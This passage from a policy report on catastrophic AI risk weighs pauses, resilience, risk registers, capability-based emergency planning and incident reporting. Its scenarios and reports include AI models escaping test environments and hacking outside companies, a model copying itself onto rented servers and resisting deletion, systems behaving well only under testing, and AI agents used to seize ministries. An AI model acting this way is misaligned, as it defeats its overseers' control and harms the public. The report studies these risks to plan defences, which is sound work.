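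The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weak point. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably meet that description already, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A legislature that wanted to stop only future systems would need a narrower definition.

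Other American bills are less targeted or less strict. One from March 2026 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The halt would apply to data centres for medical research as well as those for training dangerous models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other members of Congress introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, relies on voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to the news site Common Dreams.

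The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would carry on. However, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, and in February Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar comment about slowing down. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes both. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Their argument, like Landemore and Tang's for a global assembly, depends on leaders believing that a race could be disastrous even for the winner.

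### The case for resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people will remain in control of it. They say that a system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and that dangerous behaviour would show up at that earlier stage. They accept that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but regard this as an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve. This is one of their main disagreements with Yudkowsky and Soares.

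Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled the question. They do not trust published probabilities of AI catastrophe enough to base policy on them, so they favour measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct.

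"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill, including research on AI risks and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect all three groups to be useful whatever AI becomes. The fourth includes releasing models openly and having several competing regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and change course if the evidence changed. Changing course may be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

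Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most non-proliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or prohibiting open models. They argue that these policies rely on a single barrier, so society has little other protection if someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. They also argue that the policies concentrate power in a few companies. When many products depend on the same model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows.

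Falling costs strengthen this argument. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million four years later, and many more organisations could afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions will fail. But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the same trend that governments should act soon, while advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and should ban the research that makes it cheaper.

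Resilience also takes time to build. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids lack good defences against AI-aided cyberattacks, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They think it would help for a few months at most, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. That could still be enough time to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer system.

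People can support the policies in *AI as Normal Technology* without accepting its view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that paper's comparison of AI with earlier inventions but says its policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is exceptional.

### Layered defence

Bernardi and colleagues combine restrictions on AI with what they call adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have. They describe a chain of events that leads to harm: someone develops a capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can intervene before each step. Take an AI-aided attack on a power grid:

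- **Development:** a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with attacks.
- **Access:** it releases the model in stages.
- **Use:** police forces cooperate across borders to catch attackers, which deters others.
- **Initial harm:** the grid's operator uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software.
- **Wider damage:** hospitals have backup power, and engineers have practised restarting the grid.

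If each of these layers independently stopped half the attacks that reached it, only about 3% would get through all five (0.5^5). The calculation fails if one cause can defeat several layers at once, as a very capable hostile system might. Layers are therefore more reassuring against criminals than against a superintelligence.

The dispute is partly about whether to prevent harm by limiting what AI systems can do or by other means. Some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor or Bernardi and colleagues call resilience or adaptation, such as deterring attackers, make a catastrophe less likely without such limits.

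The Singapore Consensus of 2026 also supports a layered approach. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say society should expect some incidents even with safeguards in place. They recommend sharing incident reports between companies and countries, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with accident data, and developing AI systems that specialise in defence. This position lacks evidence, and Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Lawmakers have also done more on reporting than on response. California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit, says no American federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

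### How the best division changes

The best division depends on the chance that people can still contain a crisis once it has begun, and on how much of the spending also helps against other disasters. Suppose a government has $1 billion a year to divide between prevention and preparedness, which here covers both emergency response and resilience. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- With no spending, the expected loss from AI catastrophes is $10 billion a year.
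- Each $100 million spent on prevention cuts the remaining probability of a crisis by 10%.
- Each $100 million spent on preparedness cuts the remaining harm by 30%, but only in crises that people can contain.
- Preparedness money that also helps against other disasters, such as floods and pandemics, saves $5 in losses from them for every $1 spent.

The table shows which division saves the most, in steps of $100 million.

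| Chance of containing a crisis | No preparedness money helps elsewhere | Half of it helps elsewhere | All of it helps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% prevention | 100% prevention | 60% prevention, 40% preparedness |
| 50% | 80% prevention, 20% preparedness | 40% prevention, 60% preparedness | 100% preparedness |
| 90% | 10% prevention, 90% preparedness | 100% preparedness | 100% preparedness |

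For example, suppose people can contain half of all crises, and spending to reduce harm has no effect in the rest. Spending $800 million on prevention reduces the probability of a crisis to 43% of its original level (0.9^8). The other $200 million reduces the harm to 49% of its original level (0.7^2) in the crises that people can contain, so the average harm across all crises falls to 74.5%. Together, these reduce the expected loss to about $3.2 billion.

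Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would look at the top row, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor at the bottom right, so they could recommend opposite budgets without either being inconsistent. The extreme results come from the invented rates, and no government should abolish its prevention budget because of them. If preparedness really saved $5 for every $1 spent, it should also be funded from the flood and pandemic budgets, which would leave more of the AI budget for prevention.

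A government does not have to divide its effort the same way for every scenario, because the chance of containment differs between them. Engineers can usually restore a power grid after a cyberattack, but might never regain control of a superintelligence. It makes sense to decide the split separately for each scenario and add up the results. A country could then spend heavily on both backup power and preventing loss of control.

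Spending can also improve the chance of containment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes crises where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He argues that some investments, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown switches that only people can operate, could move a crisis from the second group to the first. Others would make an emergency shutdown less harmful. A minister might hesitate to cut off a region's electricity to stop a rogue system if people on life support would die, but would be readier to do so if hospitals had their own power.

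Gruetzemacher thinks people can build these defences on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. That is plausible for a single switch, but much harder to show for a whole economy of connected machines and people whom a system could deceive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that resilience would have no use after a catastrophe that killed everyone. It adds that exercises and local incidents can test particular recovery measures, but that applying the results to all of civilisation requires further assumptions.

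### Whether catastrophe planning neglects present harms

Critics of catastrophe planning argue that it takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Narayanan and Kapoor strengthen this argument by reasoning that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. According to a review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars, their case against heavy restrictions does not extend to laws on harms that are already happening.

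One argument for working on present incidents is that they are the best available practice for larger ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that work on current harms builds knowledge that society will need later, and give the cyber threats of the coming months as an example. Experiments have also found little sign that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. But preparing for catastrophe and addressing present harms can still compete for money. An official who spends $100 million on shutdown switches for data centres cannot spend it on helping people who were denied benefits by a faulty algorithm.

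The objection is therefore strong against measures that would help only in an extreme scenario. It is weak against measures with everyday uses, such as a reporting system that can record a biased welfare algorithm as well as an escaped AI agent. Supporters of a measure with no everyday use should have to show what it would achieve in a catastrophe and accept that there is also a case for spending the same resources on present harms.

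### Whether a plan encourages risk-taking

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences. An AI company might release a riskier model if it expects the government to contain any damage, and ministers might allow the release because they have an emergency plan. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, presents preparedness as a way to let innovation "continue at pace and at scale". Anyone who thinks the pace itself is the danger therefore has a reason to oppose the report's plan.

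CNAS replies that being unprepared does not make development safer. It fears that a disaster would cause a backlash like the one against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and says that waiting for threats to appear before introducing safeguards could lead to this. This reply will not persuade people who would welcome such a backlash, but they would have to accept the disaster that caused it.

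A plan that reduces the harm from a crisis by 30% still lowers the expected loss unless the extra risk-taking it encourages makes a crisis more than 43% more likely (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If nobody could contain the crisis, the plan would save nothing, and any extra risk-taking would increase the expected loss. The moral-hazard objection is therefore most serious in the scenario that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

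Governments can reduce moral hazard while keeping their emergency response plans. They can make companies pay for the response to incidents their models cause, and refuse to accept the existence of a plan as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

### Whether emergencies become an excuse for new powers

Narayanan and Kapoor identify three features that make a government measure extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They fear that controls on AI would keep expanding as open models improved. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions,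 and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Governments can also turn security powers against companies they dislike. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used only against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Companies can gain power from safety rules too. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that rules limiting access to the most powerful models would leave established companies with more power than everyone else, including governments.

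In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that states already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. They want the ban to bind governments as well as companies. They are not generally enthusiastic about regulation, and say in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that the American drug regulator kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves. But they concede that people might be able to develop AI on a home computer within ten years if research continues. Enforcing a ban would then be far more intrusive than counting chips in data centres. On the book's website, they also accept that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity would need another solution.

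Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance how far they would go, for example whether they would ban open models or limit researchers' freedom to move between countries. Officials who want emergency powers should answer the same question. A time-limited power to cut off a data centre customer, subject to a judge's review, is much easier to defend than an open-ended power over AI research. Having no agreed powers is also risky, because a frightened government may take broad ones during a crisis.

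### Measures that unite and divide the camps

Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government have the widest support. Narayanan and Kapoor favor them because they are useful however AI develops. Bernardi and colleagues support them because society cannot adapt to risks it doesn't know about, and CNAS does so because officials need to anticipate problems. A government that wanted to enforce a ban would need the same information and expertise. Backup power and better security for hospitals are also easy to agree on, since they help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

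Some people may accept these measures and still think them inadequate. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of a treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". People who share his view have no obvious reason to oppose whistleblower protection, but they may object if politicians pass it and then consider the problem solved.

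The camps disagree about any measure that changes who may build or own powerful AI. Open models are the clearest example, because Narayanan and Kapoor see them as protection against concentrated power, while supporters of a ban object that nobody can recall the copies. The camps disagree about licences, limits on chips and a ban on research for the same reason. Even tracking chips is contentious, because it could help verify a treaty or become the basis for the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

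Staged release is a possible compromise. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release new models gradually so that society has time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release can give defenders a head start. A government could require developers to give hospitals, grid operators and the maintainers of widely used software access to a new model some months before the public, and pay for staff to repair the flaws the model finds. Supporters of a ban would still consider the model too dangerous to build.

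## Choosing scenarios and the government capabilities they require

Before officials can write an emergency plan, they have to decide which emergencies it should cover. They can rank possible disasters and prepare for those at the top of the list, or imagine many different disasters and look for capabilities that would help in most of them. Britain uses both approaches to some extent.

### How the British risk register works

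A risk register is a government's list of serious risks, ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain keeps a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk belongs to one department, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Officials score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people's welfare, economic loss and disruption of essential services. For example, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (a 5–25% chance within five years). Panels of outside experts then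 challenge the assessments.

This system makes someone responsible for every risk on the list and lets a minister compare a flood with a terrorist attack, but it needs an estimate of how likely each risk is. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton told a House of Lords committee that Britain was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the assessment did not capture them well.

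### Whether AI falls below the cut-offs

Mengesha and colleagues report that the British assessment leaves out risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year and emerging risks more than two years away. Official documents only partly support these cut-offs.

The two-year limit was accurate in 2021, when the House of Lords committee described it in UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, called for the government to look much further ahead. In January 2023, a minister told the Lords that the main focus was the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The 2026 guide uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, and a two-year period for malicious threats because they change faster. An AI system that escaped by accident would presumably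 come under the five-year period, and an AI-aided biological attack under the two-year one.

The guide's account of the method does not mention a floor of 1 in 100,000, and its lowest likelihood band is "<0.2%". Mengesha and colleagues cite sources from 2018 and 2021, so the floor may belong to an older method or only to the classified assessment. Either way, most published forecasts for AI are above it. The table spreads each forecast's probability evenly over the period it covers.

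| Forecast | Implied annual risk | Multiple of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress: over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 1 in 700 | 140 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 1 in 3,400 | 29 |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress: over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 | 27 |
| Sceptical group in the tournament's follow-up: existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 62,000 | 1.6 |
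| Superforecasters, 2022: over 10% of humanity dies by 2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 1.25 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: fewer than 5,000 people survive by 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 0.01 |

Only the last forecast falls below the floor, although two others are close to it. The experts put the chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 16% by 2031, or roughly 1 in 30 a year. That figure is for the whole world, but even if only one in a hundred such events did serious harm in Britain, the risk there would be about 1 in 3,000 a year.

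The lowest band is a bigger problem than the floor. To score above it, a risk must reach 0.2%, which takes a likelihood of about 1 in 2,500 a year over five years, or 1 in 1,000 a year over two. A risk of 1 in 3,700 a year therefore gets the same score as a risk of one in a billion. Leaving out "highly unlikely extremes" can also remove the worst version of a risk that is on the list. A department might plan for a cyberattack that closes one region's hospitals for a week but never consider one that closes the whole country's for a month.

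### AI as a chronic risk

How officials currently classify AI probably matters more than either cut-off. They divide risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do gradual damage over many years. The guide lists AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government (2025) said in its Resilience Action Plan that it generally handles chronic risks by changing strategy or policy and keeps emergency measures for acute ones.

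There is a reasonable case for this. AI affects many other risks, and each time departments update the register, they have to show how chronic risks make acute events worse. The register can therefore list AI-aided cyberattacks under cyberattacks and AI-aided biological attacks under biological attacks, just as it has an entry for floods even though climate change makes them more likely.

Loss of control fits less well, because it is not a worse version of an event already on the list. If a model copies itself onto outside computers, the crisis has a definite start and someone has to respond within hours. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister Dan Jarvis's answer in February 2026 to a parliamentary question about adding such scenarios to the next register. He did not promise to add them, but said that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk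 and that the science ministry's separate AI risk register included loss of control.

The government could change this through its review of the assessment's method. The review is partly to consider more than one scenario for a risk, and the government will start applying the lessons in 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). If officials listed loss of control as an acute risk, a department would have to plan for it, even if its likelihood score were little better than a guess.

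### Starting from what a government must be able to do

In this section, a capability is something a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as ordering a data centre to cut off a customer, rather than something an AI model can do. In capability-based planning, officials imagine a range of crises and work out which capabilities each would require.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency shut the servers down. If no law would, there is a legal gap whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, though the likelihood still affects how much the government should pay to close it.

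Capability-based planning also guards against preparing too narrowly. Tim Watson, who directed a cyber security centre at the University of Warwick, told the House of Lords committee that listing specific disasters is useful but optimising for them often damages a society's general resilience. For example, a hospital that spends its whole emergency budget on flood barriers has nothing left for a generator.

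In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, British officials compared 23 response capabilities with the government's worst-case planning assumptions. For the first time, a dedicated team had the job of challenging the results. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that the government is acting on its "systemic findings". If the planning assumptions cover only acute risks, the 23 capabilities may leave out one needed only in an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

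### Building a table of scenarios and capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to apply this kind of planning to AI. For each of four classes of threat, they ask three questions, each with two possible answers.

| Threat class | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has AI been improving itself? |
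| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
| Cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does the AI act without human approval? |

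Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fit. The final library was slightly smaller, and the paper puts it at 28 scenarios in one part and 29 in another.

Planners can use the combinations to identify crises they might otherwise forget. An intentional cyberattack with widespread access and human approval could be hundreds of criminals using the same open model. An unintentional attack with concentrated access and no human approval resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

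Next, the team defines each capability as an action on a target. "Contain" combined with "computing power", for instance, covers the order to a data centre. There are 65 capabilities on the list. A rater takes one capability and one scenario, and finds the earliest moment when the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and the action could reach its target. The rater then answers three yes-or-no questions, which act as gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3:

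- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without preparing?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?
- Effectiveness: from 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
- Externalities, or harmful side effects: from 1, where the state only spends money and effort, to 3, where harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

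Raters write down their reasons before they give scores, so that others can see what they assumed. The method relies on the assumption that the government means well. This is a problem for the scenarios about power, because in a seizure of power the people giving the orders may be the threat.

### One row of the table

The table below rates the power to order a data centre to cut off a customer. The scenarios and ratings are invented. Severity runs from 1 (a national disaster) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

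| Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto rented servers and resists deletion | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A company's owner uses AI agents to take over ministries | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with help from a model on a laptop | No | – | – | – | – | 2 |
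| Criminals attack water companies from a rented server | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first scenario, the order could end the crisis, but officials would lose days if they had to find a legal basis for it, and other customers might lose service. In the attempted takeover, the courts and police could act instead, and a government that cut off a company for political reasons might do lasting damage. The order would not stop criminals using a laptop, but police could use existing powers against them, and the water companies could disconnect their own systems.

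A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. Mengesha and colleagues try five.

| Rule | What the capability must satisfy | Scenarios passed in this row |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | 1 of 4 |
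| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | 1 of 4 |

A planner would repeat this for every capability and rank the capabilities by the share of scenarios each one passes. Because a capability has to meet every condition, high effectiveness cannot make up for severe side effects, as it could if the planner averaged the scores. The "deployable" column shows what to prepare in advance. Here the power is applicable in three scenarios, but the government could improvise it in only one.

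### What the pilot found

The pilot shows how the method works, but its rankings are weak evidence. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, each needing up to five judgements from every rater. The team also tried using language models as raters, which could save time, but says someone must first check their ratings against experts' judgements.

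Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked highest under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on these before it has decided how much risk to accept. The rules agree partly because four of the five accept partial effectiveness, and something as broad as mobilising institutions will help a little in almost any crisis. Under the "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share. Coordination is cheap enough to be a sensible start, but a government that did nothing else might have no way to shut down an AI system.

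Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, and failures were independent, the chance that all of them would work is only 28% (0.9^12). Half-finished preparations for loss of control might therefore achieve very little, which would strengthen the case for prevention. But nobody has managed such a crisis, so the raters were guessing at which capabilities are indispensable, and a partial response might still save many lives.

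The pilot also compared what each class of threat required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because health agencies and cyber defence teams already exist, while no agency has experience recovering control of an AI system.

Four of the 13 capabilities were needed only in scenarios that threatened humanity's existence. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that wanted protection only against the very worst cases could work from this short list. No capability was indispensable in the scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Either the list is incomplete, or an emergency response cannot solve the problem of a race between developers.

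### How the choice of scenarios skews the result

The US Target Capabilities List of 2007 shows how a list of scenarios can distort planning. It drew on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. If planners counted each scenario equally, a capability useful only against terrorism would score 80%, and one useful only in the other three scenarios would score 20%. Terrorism would get four times as much weight as everything else without anyone having to argue that it should. The scenarios also kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

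Mengesha and colleagues avoid the most obvious bias by giving each class the same number of combinations. They accept the objection that equal numbers are still weights, since a loss of control then counts as much as a cyberattack, whichever is more likely. Half of the combinations for loss of control assume that AI has been improving itself, a disputed forecast. Choosing the more severe scenario for each combination biases the library further.

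The weights given to scenarios can reverse the ranking of capabilities. Suppose one capability works in all eight cyber scenarios, and another works in all eight loss-of-control scenarios and four of the scenarios about power. With 32 scenarios counted equally, the cyber capability scores 25% and the other scores 37.5%. If planners think each cyber scenario is ten times as likely as each non-cyber scenario, and weight it accordingly, the scores become 77% and 12%.

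The method leaves out likelihoods to avoid disagreement about them, but this only hides the disagreement, which returns once likelihoods are added. A government could publish the ranking of capabilities with scenarios weighted equally, by sceptics' forecasts, and by the forecasts of people who are more worried. It could start work on capabilities that rank high in all three and leave ministers to decide publicly about the rest. It should also add scenarios when the evidence changes, and set dates for checking whether it has.

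National scenario sets can help test the result. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes five possible futures for AI:

- Slow Burn: progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- Open Frontier: progress slows, but widely available AI still causes many harms.
- Augmented Growth: progress continues, the economy booms and people stay involved in most tasks.
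- Transformation Economy: progress continues and AI replaces many workers.
- Take-Off: progress accelerates sharply and AI systems with harmful goals pose severe risks.

The office gives no likelihoods and says that the real future may mix elements of all five scenarios. It built them from six uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate. For the first edition, it combined five uncertainties into 32 futures, ruled out those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. This produced a short, readable set, but the vote could easily eliminate a future that most experts found uninteresting. A country without its own scenarios could use the four in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

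These futures describe whole societies rather than particular crises, so they do not show who should do what in an emergency. They are useful for checking whether a capability would still work across them. For example, the power to cut off a data centre customer would be valuable in Take-Off, where a few companies control the best models, but much less valuable in Open Frontier, where many people could run a model on their own machines.

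Mengesha and colleagues found that every scenario in their library could happen in at least two of the five futures, but only about 14% fitted Slow Burn. People who expect progress to slow therefore have less reason to trust the study's ranking. But the Government Office for Science warns that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in ability, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI only as a chronic risk.

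### If-then commitments

Capability-based planning shows what a government should be able to do, but not when it should act. An if-then commitment specifies in advance a threshold and the action to take once it is crossed. For example, an AI company might promise that if its model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without specified safeguards. The company can make this commitment without predicting when its models will gain that ability.

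Companies' safety frameworks already contain such commitments, but each framework binds only the company that adopted it. A developer can delay its own release but cannot order another firm's data centre to cut off a customer, and a developer that accepts a large cost alone may lose business to its rivals. Thresholds also differ between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures.

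The incident-reporting rules in Europe, California and New York (where they take effect in January 2027) leave a similar gap. A report that a model has escaped is useful only if the official who receives it can find the model, contain it and repair the damage.

A state therefore needs commitments of its own. One might read: "If two independent technical teams confirm that a model is running on computers its developer does not control, a named official must order the data centres involved to cut it off within six hours." Writing down such a commitment shows which capabilities the government lacks. It needs two teams on call, a way to trace the computers, the legal power to issue the order, and a contact at each data centre who can be reached at any hour. It must also be able to check and enforce the companies' own commitments.

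Thresholds can fail because people disagree about whether something has crossed them. A clear standard of evidence helps, but a stricter standard that prevents unnecessary shutdowns can also miss more real escapes. Suppose two teams each confirm 90% of real escapes and 10% of false alarms, and their errors are independent. Relying on one team would cause ten unnecessary shutdowns for every 100 false alarms and miss 10% of real escapes. Requiring both to agree would cut the unnecessary shutdowns to one but miss 19% of real escapes. Officials could let one team's finding trigger an easily reversed step, such as limiting the customer's network access for a few hours, and require both teams to agree before a full shutdown.

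## Writing an emergency response plan

A government's emergency response plan sets out who will do what once a crisis has begun. A plan for AI has to cover detection and reporting, the criteria for declaring an emergency, leadership, legal powers, containment, public warning, cooperation with other countries, and recovery. Officials can check each part against the scenarios they have chosen.

Three 2025 documents address much of what an emergency response plan needs, though none is a finished plan. The British government commissioned RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). A second RAND team, Boudreaux and colleagues, published an outline for loss-of-control planning in October. Gruetzemacher describes it as a starting point that deals mainly with the institutions a government needs before it can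 respond. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, covered a wider range of crises in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. Gevao writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the CLTR document has four aims, anticipation, prevention, preparation and response, and that CLTR modelled it on Britain's biological security policy.

### Detection and reporting

The first person to notice an AI crisis may not recognise it as one. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that the early signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. For example, a hospital whose computers stop working will call its IT supplier rather than an AI agency.

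Detection currently depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. Once people have downloaded and changed an open model, there may be nobody monitoring it.

Governments can add other sources of warning. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with AI company staff and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. Somani and colleagues suggest tracking computing resources and protecting whistleblowers. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, proposed in March 2026 that outside monitors look for unusual patterns in what AI systems produce, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm. According to the House of Lords Library, the Center for AI Safety wants cloud companies to be liable for escaped AI systems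 running on their machines. This liability would give the companies a reason to look for such systems.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why a plan needs more than one source of warning. The forum post *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* says that the agents began trying to leave their test environment on 9 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI reportedly did not realise this until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July, nine or ten days after the first attempt, though the story of the call is second-hand. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). Senator Sanders' office said that discovery took nearly two weeks, which is closer to the twelve days that passed before the announcement.

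Early accounts also understated how far the incident had spread. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, recorded a breach at one company and no theft of customer data. Ten days after the announcement, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the incident had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported. Officials should therefore treat the first list of victims as a minimum.

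On 29 July an outside testing company, Irregular, told OpenAI about a separate incident involving its models. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI (2026). Ministers would probably turn to the institute for advice in a crisis, so British planners need a second technical team in case the institute is investigating itself.

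### Why a duty to report is not a plan to respond

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives most of those in the table. California's general limit of 15 days comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Place | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
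| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
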